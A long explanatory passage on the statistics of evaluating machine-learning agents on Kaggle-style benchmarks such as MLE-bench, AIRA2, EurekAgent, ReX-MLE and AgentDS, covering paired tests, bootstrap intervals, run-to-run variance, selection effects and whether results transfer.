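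Automation can reduce the work of preparing tasks, but not of collecting new data. Du and colleagues used language-model agents to turn old Kaggle competitions into training tasks for MLExpert. The agents wrote the scoring programs and checked for problems such as examples that appeared in both the training and test sets. Human reviewers did a final check and still rejected six of 160 tasks because of faulty labels or scoring.

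Contests that ended after the model's training cutoff take less work to set up, because the data and the human leaderboard already exist. The agent must still be kept from finding the solutions online, and contests stop qualifying when developers switch to a newer model with a later cutoff. The cutoff should also cover any later training, since a developer can add recent material after the main training run. Jin and colleagues favoured recent competitions for their tests but warn that the language models may still have seen some of the solutions.

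Entering an agent in a live contest gives the strongest protection against known answers, but entrants share code while the contest is running, and agents make that code easier to copy. In Parameter Golf, an open competition run by OpenAI, the vast majority of entrants mentioned using coding agents. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports that many submissions were small changes to entries that already scored well. An agent could therefore rank highly in such a contest by improving someone else's work, so its developers should report which public code it used.

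Restricting internet access is the easiest remedy and should be standard for old competitions. A complete ban would also stop the agent from downloading pretrained networks, which human entrants can often use, so it is better to provide local copies of approved models, software and documentation. Blocking specific websites is less reliable because solutions can appear on sites that nobody thought to block.

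A good compromise for a researcher with a small budget is to run the agent on many old competitions with restricted access, then on five or ten that ended after the model's training cutoff. The old competitions provide a large enough sample to compare versions of the agent, and the recent ones show whether it still beats the human notebooks and AutoML when the language model can't have seen the solutions.

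## Testing whether a small gain exceeds the noise

In the invented parcel contest, the agent's AUC of 0.866 beats the updated notebook's 0.863. Even if both sides had the same budget and hardware and the agent never saw the answers, the lead of 0.003 could be luck. It could come from the parcels that happened to be in the test set, from an unusually good run, or from picking the best of many versions of the agent. When a claim covers a whole benchmark, the result also depends on which competitions were chosen. An error bar that covers one of these sources of chance usually leaves out the others.

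### Which rows are in the test set

Suppose the delivery company labels each parcel "late" or "on time" and counts the correct labels. The agent gets 0.4 percentage points more of them right than the notebook. Most parcels reveal nothing about which is better, because both label them correctly or both get them wrong. A paired test (here, McNemar's test) uses only the rows where one side is right and the other is wrong. If b is the number of rows that only the agent gets right, and c the number that only the notebook gets right, then

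z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

If the two were equally good, each of these rows would be like a coin toss, as in the sign test on AgentGA's wins. The difference b − c would average zero, with a standard deviation of √(b + c), so z is the lead measured in standard deviations. It would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 by chance about 5% of the time.

| Rows in the test set | Only the agent is right | Only the notebook is right | z | 95% interval for the gain, in points |
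|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 34 | 26 | 1.03 | −0.4 to 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 170 | 130 | 2.31 | 0.1 to 0.7 |
| 100,000 | 1,700 | 1,300 | 7.30 | 0.3 to 0.5 |

The same 0.4-point gain is much stronger evidence of a real difference with 10,000 rows than with 2,000. Two equally good solutions would differ this much about 30% of the time with 2,000 rows, but only about 2% of the time with 10,000.

The result on 2,000 rows doesn't show that the agent and the notebook are equally good, because the interval includes a gain of one point. In *Machine learning for medical imaging*, Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022) warn against this common misreading of a non-significant result.

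Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. If both solutions are about 90% accurate and the researcher treats their scores as coming from separate test sets of 10,000 rows, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 10,000), or 0.42 points. The paired standard error is 0.17 points, because a difficult set of parcels lowers both scores and so has little effect on the difference between them. Outsiders can't run the paired test if the developers publish only the two accuracy figures, so developers should release their predictions for each row.

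The same formula gives the test-set size needed. When two solutions disagree on 3% of rows, as in the table, a true gain of 0.4 points needs about 7,200 rows to give an average z of 1.96. With that many rows, the test would still miss the gain about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 14,700 rows. Varoquaux and Cheplygina recommend at least several hundred test cases, and ideally thousands, but a comparison between two good solutions can need more.

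These calculations assume that the rows are independent. If a van breaks down, all its parcels are late, so 10,000 parcels from 300 vans contain less information than 10,000 unrelated ones. The researcher should treat the van as the unit of analysis.

AUC needs a different method, usually the bootstrap, because it depends on how the model ranks late parcels against punctual ones and isn't an average over rows. The researcher draws a new test set of the same size from the original, with replacement, so some parcels appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher then calculates both solutions' AUCs on this set and subtracts one from the other. After 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences gives an approximate interval. If it runs from −0.001 to 0.007, the agent's lead of 0.003 could easily be noise. Using the same resampled rows for both solutions each time preserves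 the benefit of pairing. To account for parcels that share a van, the researcher draws whole vans instead of single parcels.

*MLE-World* trains a model to predict the output of machine-learning programs without running them. The model's predictions matched the real output for 77.9% of 1,700 programs, with a standard error of 1.0 point, estimated from 2,000 bootstrap resamples. The simple formula for the standard error of a percentage, √(0.779 × 0.221 / 1,700), gives the same result, so the bootstrap is useful mainly for metrics that have no such formula.

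The bootstrap can't reliably estimate noise when the test set is tiny. MLE-bench's kidney contest has three test images, so resampling them with replacement can produce just ten different sets.

### Which run the developers report

A statistical test on rows compares two finished sets of predictions. It can show that the pipeline from one run beats the notebook, which may be enough for a company that plans to use that pipeline. A claim about the agent itself also depends on what the agent would produce in other runs.

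The results of AIRA2, Meta's eight-GPU agent, show how much runs can vary. In a contest on outlining organs in abdominal scans, its three 24-hour runs with Gemini 3 Pro had an average percentile rank of 26, but ranged from the 5th percentile to the 68th. From a single run, a developer could have concluded either that the agent beats two-thirds of entrants or that it can't do the task. In the contest on identifying horror authors, all three runs were between the 97th and 99th percentiles, so a single run would have been enough.

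Hambardzumyan and colleagues present these ranges as 95% intervals, but the ranges appear to be the lowest and highest of the three runs, which is what the bootstrap gives with so few runs. A resample of three runs has a 1 in 27 chance (3.7%) of containing the worst run three times, so the interval's lower end, the 2.5th percentile, is the worst run. The true range of outcomes could be wider.

The best remedy is to average several runs and report how much they differ. If s is the standard deviation between runs, the average of n runs has a standard error of s/√n. ScienceFlow's three passes through MLE-bench earned 54, 53 and 51 medals, an average medal rate of 70.2% with a standard error of 1.2 points. Three runs give only a rough estimate of s, so the 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors on either side of the average instead of the usual two, from about 65% to 75%.

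If other agents vary as much as ScienceFlow, with a standard deviation of about two points, developers would need about 16 passes per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a true two-point difference. At 1,800 GPU-hours per pass, that is 28,800 GPU-hours per agent. Few developers can run that many passes, so they should give little weight to a two-point lead on the full benchmark.

Toledo and colleagues chose MLE-bench Lite partly because, with only 22 competitions, they had enough computing power for more runs. They made 20 runs per competition in their main experiments, and cautioned that another group's six or fewer runs might be too few for firm conclusions. Their error bars come from a stratified bootstrap, which resamples the runs within each competition but always keeps the same 22 competitions. This works well for comparing agents on those 22, but it doesn't show how they would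 do on others.

### Which competitions are in the benchmark

Each of the 75 competitions in MLE-bench accounts for 1.33 percentage points of the medal rate, and each of the 22 in MLE-bench Lite accounts for 4.5. Adding or removing a few competitions can therefore change an agent's medal rate by more than the gaps between leading agents.

The standard error from this source is easy to estimate. If an agent wins medals in 61% of 75 competitions, and the competitions are a random sample from a larger group, the standard error is

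√(0.61 × 0.39 / 75) = 0.056, or 5.6 points

The error bars on MLE-bench's leaderboard are usually much smaller because they measure only the variation between runs, typically three, and every run covers the same 75 competitions. ScienceFlow's standard error is 1.2 points when it includes only this variation, but about 5.3 points when it also includes the variation from the choice of competitions. The smaller figure is appropriate for a claim about these 75 competitions, but a claim about Kaggle competitions in general requires the larger one. Even the larger figure may be too small, because the benchmark's developers picked the competitions by hand and new ones could differ systematically from them.

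Standard errors reported side by side can measure different things. In Hambardzumyan and colleagues' main results, AIRA2 has a medal rate of 72.2% with a standard error of 4.7 points, and its rival CobraAgent has 78.9% with a standard error of 1.1 points. AIRA2's standard error matches the formula above with all 90 of its runs (three at each of 30 competitions) counted separately. CobraAgent's matches the variation between three passes over the competitions, which won 24, 24 and 23 medals. The formula used for AIRA2 would give CobraAgent a standard error of 4.3 points, so the reported figures don't show that CobraAgent is four times as consistent.

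Treating all 90 runs as independent also understates the uncertainty of a claim about new competitions, because the three runs at each competition tend to end the same way. If they always did, there would be only 30 independent results, and AIRA2's standard error would be 8.2 points. The actual standard error is between that and the figure for 90 independent runs. Resampling whole competitions, with all their runs, automatically accounts for this correlation.

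Comparing two agents on the same competitions is easier because the paired test works here too. Suppose one agent wins 46 medals out of 75 and another wins 42. If their results differ in only ten competitions, the first agent must have won seven of these and the second three. Two equally good agents would produce a split at least this favourable to the first agent 17% of the time. The lead of 5.3 percentage points is therefore weak evidence that the first agent is better, even though it looks large compared with the usual error bars.

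Developers sometimes leave competitions out on purpose. *MLE-World* used 17 of the 22 competitions in MLE-bench Lite and dropped five on which its agents rarely made progress. This is reasonable when comparing search methods, because a task that every method fails doesn't help rank them. But the average over the remaining 17 is a poor guide to how the agent would do on the full set, and it isn't comparable with scores from all 22.

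### EurekAgent's six medals out of seven

The evaluation of EurekAgent, a system from Tsinghua and Renmin universities, shows how little a small set of tasks can prove. In each round, one coding-agent session proposes up to three ideas, and separate sessions develop them in parallel. *EurekAgent* (Xin, Siow and colleagues, 2026) reports a single run on each of seven competitions from MLE-bench Lite, using Claude Code and the open model GLM-5.1. The system won six medals (85.71%), one more than each of the five best rivals on the leaderboard (71.43%). Xin and colleagues conclude that EurekAgent ranks first on this set.

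EurekAgent leads by one competition, with six out of seven against five. The usual formula for a 95% interval fails with so few tasks, because for six out of seven it gives a range of 60% to an impossible 112%. The Wilson interval, which suits small samples better, runs from about 49% to 97% for six out of seven and from 36% to 92% for five, so the two intervals overlap over most of their range. A paired test doesn't show a clear difference either. Even in the case most favourable to EurekAgent, where it matched a rival in six competitions and beat it in the seventh, two equally good agents that differed once would produce that result half the time.

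Xin and colleagues were careful in some respects. Where a rival had several runs, they used the upper end of its reported range, which favours the rival. They also chose the competitions with a rule based on earlier agents' medal rates, taking two easy, two medium and three hard ones. This gives a better mix than picking favourites, but seven tasks are still less informative than 22. Running the other 15 would have been a simple improvement, but would have roughly tripled the cost.

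The comparison has other problems that more tasks wouldn't solve. EurekAgent can search the web for existing open-source solutions, which MLE-bench forbids. It also receives official scores from a hidden evaluator as it works. If those scores came from the test data, the result would be a form of oracle selection.

The 85.71% figure is too precise because the result could only be a multiple of one-seventh. Reporting it as "six of seven, one run each" would be more informative.

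### Choosing among many candidates

The best of several validation scores is partly luck, as the example of eight parcel solutions showed, and the effect grows with the number of candidates. If 100 candidates are equally good, the best will score about 2.5 standard deviations above its true value, compared with 1.4 for the best of eight. The agent may also discard a better solution because its score was unlucky.

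Toledo and colleagues measured how much choosing the final solution by validation score lowers an agent's medal rate. Their agents searched with validation scores as usual, but the researchers then picked the solution with the best test score. This raised medal rates on MLE-bench Lite by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the agent. By comparison, the new operators had added about six points to the greedy agent's rate.

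The agents were then allowed to use test scores throughout the search as well. This did not further improve the results of the tree-search and evolutionary agents, so their validation scores had guided the search well enough and the loss came from the final choice. For the two greedy agents, the total gain grew to 15.0 and 16.6 points, with more than 60% of it coming from the final choice.

A better selection rule couldn't recover all of these points, because some solutions got the best test scores by luck. But the agent often ranked the right solution near the top. When Toledo and colleagues took the three solutions with the best validation scores and counted the best test result among them, medal rates rose by about 10 points. Scoring an agent this way would be fair only if its human competitors could also submit three final answers.

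The loss also seemed to grow with time. Over 24 hours, AIDE's medal rate kept rising when estimated from its validation scores, but its actual medal rate levelled off and then fell slightly. Toledo and colleagues called this overfitting, meaning that the agent had adapted its solutions to the particular rows in its validation data.

Several of the same researchers later proposed a different explanation in the AIRA2 paper. They argue that the validation scores were unreliable because the agent calculated them itself, often on a different split of the data each time. A mediocre solution could score higher than a better one because it got an easier split. A bug could also make a solution look better than it was. In a contest on predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, an agent's code stored the correct answers as text but set the scoring function to expect the numbers 0, 1 and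 2. The function returned a perfect log loss of 0.0 whatever the predictions were. A greedy search would have treated this solution as the best for the rest of the run.

To prevent this, AIRA2 divides the labelled data into three parts before the search begins, and uses the same division in every run.

| Part | Share of the data | What the agent receives | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 80% | The data and the answers | Training models |
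| Search set | 10% | Only a score for each solution | Deciding which solutions to develop |
| Final validation set | 10% | Nothing | Choosing the solution to submit |

A separate program scores every solution, so the agent never reports its own results. Hambardzumyan and colleagues compared this protocol with a version in which the agent scored its own work on changing splits. With the protocol, the average percentile rank rose from 71.8 after 24 hours to 76.0 after 72, while without it the average was 56.8 and then 56.3. The paper attributes gains of 13.0 points at 24 hours and 18.4 at 72 to the protocol, which are slightly smaller than the differences between these averages but still well beyond the noise.

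Another comparison suggests that AIRA2 did not memorize the search set. Choosing the final solution by its search score gave about the same test results as choosing it by its score on the untouched final validation set, and test results kept improving over time under both methods. If AIRA2 had adapted its solutions to the rows of the search set, choosing by search score should have given worse test results, and those results should have declined over time. The final choice was still imperfect, since picking by test score would have added about four percentile points after 24 hours.

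This is good evidence that inconsistent scoring caused most of AIRA2's decline. It also suggests that the third part of the split contributed little, and that most of the benefit came from scoring every solution the same way on hidden answers. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. It also doesn't prove that the same explanation holds for Toledo and colleagues' agents, which used a different language model and fewer GPUs. Hambardzumyan and colleagues accept that true overfitting could still become a problem as agents get more compute.

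On a small dataset, the loss of 20% of the training data could matter more than the better choice of solution.

Kaggle's history suggests that people can reuse a fixed, hidden test set many times without much harm. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared public and private leaderboards in 120 competitions and, somewhat to their surprise, found little evidence of substantial overfitting. The public leaderboard resembles AIRA2's search set because, in both, a separate program scores every entry on the same hidden answers.

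There are exceptions, especially with small test sets. Varoquaux and Cheplygina take the Kaggle results to mean that overfitting is less of a problem with at least several thousand test cases. In slides on model evaluation, Varoquaux cites a contest with €10,000 in prizes for diagnosing autism from brain images, where entrants overfit the public data.

Developers create the same problem when they test many versions of an agent and publish the best. If 20 versions are no better than a control, the chance that at least one will pass a test at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%, assuming the tests are independent. *MLE-World* reports an improvement of "up to 22.1%", which comes from the best of its five search methods. All five beat the agent without the prediction model, which is better evidence than the largest gain alone. But all five comparisons use the same baseline runs, so if those runs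 scored low by chance, every method would look better than it is.

The cleanest solution is to choose the final version of the agent on one set of competitions, then test it once on another set. If there are too few competitions for that, the developers should say how many versions they tried and use a stricter significance threshold. A common rule is to divide the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons, so five versions would each need to pass at 1%.

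### Why tiny gains move many ranks

On a crowded leaderboard, a tiny change in score can look like a big improvement. Suppose the parcel contest had 2,000 teams, and 600 of them had AUCs spread evenly between 0.840 and 0.843. Within that range, an agent that gained 0.001 would pass 200 teams and rise ten percentile points. A chance difference of 0.002 between test sets would move it 400 places.

Ties make the jumps even larger. In the knee-scan contest, 287 of 6,299 teams had the same score, so the smallest possible improvement on it was worth 287 places, or 4.6 percentile points.

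For eight medical-imaging contests on Kaggle, Varoquaux and Cheplygina compared the gap between the winner and an entry at the edge of the top 10% with the noise. They measured the noise by how much entrants' scores changed between the public and private test data. In five contests, the noise was larger than the gap. In a sixth, on finding collapsed lungs, scores fell from the public to the private data by more than the gap. The gap was larger than the noise only in the other two contests, on COVID-19 scans and on outlining nerves.

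Some of the test sets were very small. The one for a contest on diagnosing schizophrenia had 120 cases, and the one for a lung cancer contest had at most 1,000, according to Varoquaux's slides. An accuracy of 80% measured on 120 cases has a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The nerve contest, where the winner did stand out, had about 5,500 test images.

The comparison probably overstates the noise in the final rankings somewhat, because a change between two test sets includes the luck in both. Still, when an agent finishes 50 places behind the winner of such a contest, or 50 places ahead of a human expert, the gap may be due to luck alone.

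Medals make small gains harder to interpret because they depend on a sharp score cut-off. EurekAgent's seven competitions include two of the three that MLE-bench's maintainers list as crowded, one on toxic comments and one from the Playground series. Earlier agents won medals in only 9.1% and 0.4% of attempts at them. In either competition, a very small change in score could decide whether an agent wins a medal, and therefore whether EurekAgent leads its rivals.

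Hambardzumyan and colleagues prefer percentile ranks to medals, partly because a medal rate doesn't change when an agent improves from the 5th percentile to the 55th. Percentile ranks avoid the medal cut-off, but they exaggerate small score differences wherever many teams have similar scores. A researcher can show the problem by converting both ends of the score's bootstrap interval into ranks. Reporting "between 300th and 700th of 2,000" is more accurate than reporting "480th".

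### How large the gain is in practice

With enough test data, even a useless improvement becomes statistically significant. Researchers therefore also need a measure of size, and ranks are a poor one. A better choice is the share of the gap between a simple control and the best known score that the agent closes:

share closed = (agent − control) / (best known − control)

In the parcel contest, the gradient-boosting library with default settings scored 0.848 and the agent scored 0.866. If the winner's solution scores 0.872 when retrained on the same data, the agent closes 0.018 of the 0.024 gap between the library and the winner, or 75%. The greedy loop, at 0.865, closes 71%, so the rest of the agent's design accounts for about four percentage points. The formula also works for metrics where lower is better, because the signs cancel.

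This is close to the measure Clark used at DrivenData, with the organisers' starter solution as the control. *MLRC-Bench* (2025), a set of seven research problems from machine-learning competitions, uses the same idea. The best agent it tested closed 9.3% of the gap between the baseline and the top human score. Current agents are much stronger, but the figure shows why the measure is useful, since reporting only that the agent improved on the baseline would have been true but would have given a far better impression.

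A shared scale also lets researchers average results from contests with different metrics. Upgini's *MLE-Bench Tabular Leaderboard* replaces the medal rate with a normalized score for this reason.

The result depends on the control, so the researcher should choose it in advance. If AutoML's 0.862 replaces the default library's 0.848, the same agent closes only 40% of the gap. An agent that beats the best known score has a share above 100%. The share becomes unstable when the control scores almost as well as the winner. If the control scores 0.848 and the winner 0.850, a chance difference of 0.001 changes the share by 50 percentage points. In that case it is better to report the raw scores and say that the contest can't separate good solutions from excellent ones.

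A company can also decide on the smallest gain worth having before it sees the results. Varoquaux and Cheplygina favour this approach, called superiority testing, which checks whether the improvement exceeds that threshold instead of zero. Suppose the delivery company needs at least 0.2 percentage points more correct labels to justify replacing the notebook. On 10,000 parcels, the interval for the agent's gain runs from 0.1 to 0.7 points, so the gain is probably real but may be too small. On 100,000 parcels, it runs from 0.3 to 0.5 points, so the agent passes because the whole interval is above the threshold.

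The threshold for a worthwhile gain should be based on costs. If the company ships a million parcels a month, a gain of 0.4 percentage points means 4,000 more correct labels. If each of these is worth 50 cents, the gain is worth $2,000 a month. A pipeline that costs $3,000 a month more to run than the notebook would lose money even if the gain were statistically significant.

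## Judging what a gain shows about general ability

Suppose the agent's lead in the parcel contest survives a larger test set and repeated runs, and its makers announce that it is a better data scientist than the notebook's author. Their conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The gain is real, meaning that it exceeds the noise.
2. The agent's own work produced the gain, rather than extra resources or leaked answers.
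3. The tasks represent the work that data scientists do.
4. The result carries over to new tasks.

Repeated runs and statistical tests can show that a gain is real, and automated controls, matched budgets and leakage checks can show what caused it. But an agent whose gain passes all these checks could still be a poor data scientist if contests leave out important parts of the job or if the agent does well only on the kinds of problem that Kaggle hosts.

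### What a competition decides in advance

Someone has to define a problem before anyone can compete to solve it. The delivery company had to decide whether "late" meant an hour or a day after the promised time, which parcels to include and how to score the predictions. These choices can matter more than the model. If failing to flag a late parcel costs the company five times as much as a false warning, the entry with the highest AUC may not save the most money.

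In *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, Hand (2006) gives examples from banking. Lenders commonly count a customer as in default after three months of missed payments, but four months might be a more useful definition if the economy changed. A bank also sees repayment only from customers it lends to, so a model trained on past borrowers may be misleading about applicants in general. In *Rejoinder*, a reply to comments on the paper, Hand (2006) adds that clients often cannot formulate a precise question at all.

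Contests give entrants the question, the data and the metric, so a high rank doesn't show whether an agent would choose them well. It doesn't show this about a human winner either, but an employer can look at a person's past projects and ask about them in an interview. A skilled competitor still directed the work in NVIDIA's guided win, even though the contest had already made those choices.

A fuller test would give agents and experts a company's raw records and a business problem, then ask independent reviewers to judge both the question each side chose to answer and the model it built. Reviewers would sometimes disagree, and their time would be expensive, which helps explain why most benchmarks use problems with a single score.

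### Small gains and changing data

Hand mainly argues that small gains in accuracy often disappear in practice. He starts with diminishing returns, which arise because simple methods capture the strongest patterns in the data and leave later methods less to improve. He took ten datasets at random and compared the best published error rate on each with that of linear discriminant analysis, a simple method from 1936. He then measured both methods against always guessing the most common class, and calculated what share of the best method's improvement the simple method achieves. On the Segmentation dataset, guessing has an error rate of 76.0%, the simple method 8.3% and the best method 1.4%. The simple method therefore achieves 67.7 of the 74.6 percentage points of improvement, or 91%. Its lowest share on any of the ten datasets is 85%.

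Hand then argues that the remaining gain may not survive a change in the data. He trained linear discriminant analysis and a more complex decision tree on 2,500 of the first 5,000 customers in a UK bank's personal loan records. The tree's mistakes were less costly at first, but its advantage had begun to fade by about the 40,000th customer. The loans ran for two years, so the bank couldn't have known how the first 5,000 turned out until about that point. Much of the tree's advantage would have gone by the time the bank could have used it.

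Friedman's published reply, *Comment* (2006), accepts most of Hand's premises but denies that recent progress was an illusion. He points out that the simple method makes nearly six times as many errors as the best one on the Segmentation dataset. If one program that reads postal codes makes twice as many errors as another, the post office pays twice as much to deal with misdirected mail, however well both programs compare with guessing. Friedman also argues that modern methods have settings that stop them from fitting the training data too closely, and that changing data is less common in science and engineering than in finance.

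Stine (2006), in *Comment*, agrees that changing data are a serious problem. He helped a company build a model to identify promising job applicants, which required waiting two years to see which employees succeeded. By then the economy and the pool of applicants had changed. The company had also rearranged its application form to emphasise the questions the model used. The model was a disappointment. But Stine wants more evidence from real applications that complex models fail, and he notes that a small gain in accuracy might be worth a lot of money.

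Holte (2006), in *Elaboration on Two Points*, adds an exception to Hand's argument. When researchers are uncertain about how serious each kind of error will be or how common each class will be, they can compare two models over the whole range of possibilities. A small gain that holds across that range is still useful.

In his rejoinder, Hand agrees that the field had made substantial advances and that the ratio of errors may be the sensible measure for postal codes. He still maintains that statistical significance is no help if future data come from a different distribution. In the parcel contest, a test on 100,000 parcels from last year can establish that the agent's pipeline was better last year, but the company wants to know whether it will be better next year.

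The argument applies to human experts too. A winning Kaggle entry is often a large ensemble tuned to one dataset, so it is at least as vulnerable to changing data as an agent's pipeline. The agent's lead of 0.003 over the updated notebook may widen or disappear on new data. The leads over a default gradient-boosting library, 0.018 for the agent and 0.015 for the notebook, are more likely to last. The company could test this by freezing both pipelines and scoring them on the following year's parcels, then retraining both and scoring them again.

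In another reply, Gayler suggests comparing how much effort a modeller needs to reach a given level of accuracy, and Hand welcomes the idea. On this measure, an agent could be valuable without beating the expert's score. If it can rebuild a pipeline for a few hundred dollars when the data change, the company can afford to rebuild it more often.

### Medical imaging

Hand's examples involve new data for the same problem, but an agent also has to cope with new kinds of problem. The strongest evidence that success on Kaggle may not transfer to these comes from medical imaging. *ReX-MLE* (Kenia, Zhang and Rajpurkar, 2025) adapted 20 challenges from ten competitions on Grand Challenge, a site for medical-imaging contests. Many of the challenges involve outlining a structure, such as a tumour or blood vessel, in a three-dimensional scan.

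The three agents tested, AIDE, ML-Master and R&D-Agent, had all done well on MLE-bench. Each ran on GPT-5 and had 24 hours per challenge on a machine with H100 GPUs. The agents received the training data, the test scans without answers, a sample submission and a program for scoring their own validation results. Each agent attempted each challenge once, making 60 attempts in all.

Thirty-two of these attempts finished at the 0th percentile and three produced no valid submission. The average percentile was 12.2 for R&D-Agent, 9.1 for AIDE and 4.5 for ML-Master.

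These percentiles are not comparable with those on MLE-bench. Kenia and colleagues ranked the agents only against the top ten human entries, or fewer if ten were not available, so an agent at the 0th percentile did worse than all of them but did not necessarily come last in the contest. In a contest with 200 entries, an agent in 11th place would be at the 95th percentile of the full leaderboard but at the 0th percentile on this scale.

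Judged by raw score, most of the agents were far from 11th place. One challenge, on outlining the damage from strokes, used the Dice score, which is 0 when the predicted and true regions don't overlap and 1 when they match exactly. The best human entry scored 0.79, while the three agents scored 0.04, 0.02 and 0.00, too low for a doctor to use their outlines.

Lack of knowledge doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. In another experiment, Kenia and colleagues gave the agents the winners' reports for ten medical contests from MLE-bench. The reports described the methods but didn't include the full code. Scores improved in 9 of the 30 combinations of agent and contest, got worse in 16 and stayed the same in 5. Kenia and colleagues conclude that the agents couldn't do the engineering needed to turn a good method into a working program. The agents also typically used only 10–20% of the GPU's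 memory while training.

This result also makes contamination less of a concern in these contests, because an agent that can't use a winning report it has just been given is unlikely to get much help from a vague trace of that report in its language model's training data.

Kenia and colleagues also argue that neither more time nor a different language model would solve the problem. The evidence for this is weaker because they tested only four challenges, with one run each. With 72 hours instead of 24, R&D-Agent's average percentile on these four rose from 25 to 33 and ML-Master's rose from 0 to 14.5, but AIDE's fell from 16.5 to 6. Variation between runs could explain any of these changes.

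The choice of language model made a large difference in the stroke challenge. ML-Master scored 0.00 (no overlap) with GPT-5, 0.46 with Gemini 3 Pro and 0.65 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Kenia and colleagues call such effects secondary because 0.65 is only at the 25th percentile. But the score rose from 0.00 to 0.65 with no change to the scaffold, which suggests that the failure was not inherent to the agent.

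Much stronger language models have appeared since ReX-MLE. In 2026, Gao and colleagues' AutoScientists, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, beat 46% of leaderboard entries on four biomedical imaging tasks. The tasks and the scale are different, so this doesn't measure progress on ReX-MLE, but it makes it unlikely that agents are generally unable to handle medical images. Imaging was still AutoScientists' weakest category. ReX-MLE is therefore good evidence that the agents of 2025 performed far worse outside the kinds of task they were designed for, but we can't infer much from it about how large the gap is now.

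### A clue hidden in a photograph

Data scientists also need to notice when important information is outside the main table. Luo, Du and colleagues illustrated this with an invented insurance problem in *Can Agentic AI Match the Performance of Human Data Scientists?* (2025). They generated 2,000 home-insurance policies, half for training and half for testing, and the task was to predict each home's losses over the next year. The table included the house's value and age, the type of wall, the storm risk and the owner's credit score, but not the condition of the roof, which was visible only in a computer-generated aerial image.

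The roof affects the expected loss far more than anything in the table does. In the formulas that generated the losses, a bad roof multiplies the expected number of claims by about 11 (e^2.4) and the average size of a claim by about 7.4 (e^2), so a house with a bad roof has about 81 times the expected loss of an otherwise identical house with a good one. Having wooden walls instead of brick raises the expected loss by only 2%.

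The study measured performance with the normalised Gini coefficient, which is 0 for a random ranking of the houses by risk and 1 for a perfect one.

| Method | Gini |
|---|---|
| "Agentic AI": table only | 0.38 |
| Table and image features grouped into three types | 0.50 |
| Table and roof condition as judged by GPT-4o mini | 0.73 |
| Table and full image features | 0.77 |
| Table and true roof condition | 0.83 |
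| True formulas | 0.84 |

The study tested no AI agents, although the paper concludes that agentic AI can't match human data scientists in this setting. The "agentic AI" result comes from a random forest, a standard decision-tree method, which Luo and colleagues trained on the table alone because they assumed an agent would ignore the photographs. No human data scientists took part either. The other rows of results stand in for what they might do, and the same random forest produced every result except the last.

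The experiment shows that ignoring the photographs greatly reduces performance, though the formulas made that almost certain. It also gives a reason to doubt the conclusion. GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024, judged the roofs well enough to nearly double the Gini coefficient. An agent could have done the same if it had looked at the photographs, so the important question is whether it would think to do so.

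### AgentDS

The same group then tested real agents. *AgentDS Technical Report* (Luo, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes 17 prediction challenges in six industries, such as forecasting demand for food products and detecting insurance fraud. The data are again synthetic. Each challenge has a main table and useful extra material, such as photographs, customer reviews or PDF documents.

In October 2025, 29 teams totaling 80 people competed on these challenges. Luo and colleagues later ran Claude Code and two data-analysis tools, Julius AI and MorphMind, on the same challenges and worked out where each would have ranked. All three agents used Claude Opus 4.7.

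| | Human teams | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Time | ten days for all 17 challenges | ten minutes per challenge |
| People | up to four per team | none |
| AI tools | any available in October 2025 | a language model from April 2026 |
| Result counted | up to 100 submissions per challenge | best submission within ten minutes |

MorphMind came 9th, Claude Code 10th and Julius AI 11th. Luo and colleagues conclude that agents struggle with reasoning that depends on industry knowledge, and that the best results come from people working with AI.

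The time limits make it hard to draw the first conclusion. An agent had 170 minutes for all 17 challenges, while a team of four could work on them for ten days. That gave the agent ten minutes per challenge, barely enough to train one image model, let alone compare several. Luo and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4.7 a single prompt and ran the script it wrote. This scored 0.391, compared with 0.458 for Claude Code using the same model. Claude Code could test and revise its work, but the script from the single prompt could run for up to an hour, six times the agent's whole budget for a challenge. A run of several hours would show much better whether agents can find and use the extra material.

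The challenges also favour people by design. While building the data, Luo and colleagues repeatedly checked that standard methods applied to the table alone did worse than methods that used the extra material. This is a sensible way to test whether an agent notices that material, but it can't show how often ordinary work depends on such material, because the designers put a hidden clue in every challenge. The single-prompt tests were harder still, since the language models received only the file names of images and PDFs, so GPT-5.5's score of 0.04 on challenges with PDFs is unsurprising.

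MorphMind, the best agent, ranked 9th out of 29, which makes it look stronger than it was. In a challenge with n entrants, the team in place r scored (n + 1 − r) / n, and a team that didn't enter scored zero. The overall score was the average over the six industries. Many teams skipped most of the challenges, so the median overall score was 0.156. A team that won every challenge in one industry and skipped the other five industries would have scored 1/6, or 0.167, and finished in the top half. MorphMind attempted every challenge and scored 0.510, so it typically finished around the middle of the teams that entered a given challenge, while the winning team scored 0.860.

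Two members of the research group disclose in the paper that they are affiliated with the company that makes MorphMind. This is a reason to be cautious about MorphMind's narrow lead over Claude Code, but it doesn't much affect the comparison between agents and people, because Claude Code finished only one place lower.

The claim that people working with AI do better than either alone is harder to support, because every team could use AI and there was no group of unaided people to compare them with. The teams' reports do suggest what people contributed. In the healthcare challenges, some compared patients' vital signs with medically normal ranges to create new input features. Others rejected a model with a slightly better validation score because they suspected overfitting. Several teams tried fully autonomous agents and gave up on them, in one case because they needed too much prompting and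 cost too much. But these accounts describe the agents of October 2025, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a competition can't provide a controlled test of different ways of working with AI.

AgentDS shows that in ten minutes an agent can match a typical entrant on problems built to expose its weaknesses, but falls well short of the best teams. Those teams had far more time, so the gap can't be attributed to human expertise alone. The datasets are public, so other researchers could run newer agents for longer on the same challenges.

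### Evidence that skills carry over

The best argument for transfer is that agents have improved on many different tasks. MLE-bench includes images, text, audio and tables, and medal rates have risen in all three complexity tiers. An agent that had learned only a few tricks for tabular data could not have achieved this. After training mostly on old Kaggle contests, Du and colleagues' MLExpert also matched the published result on more tasks from scientific papers than before. Google makes a similar case for ERA, which it has tested on scientific problems.

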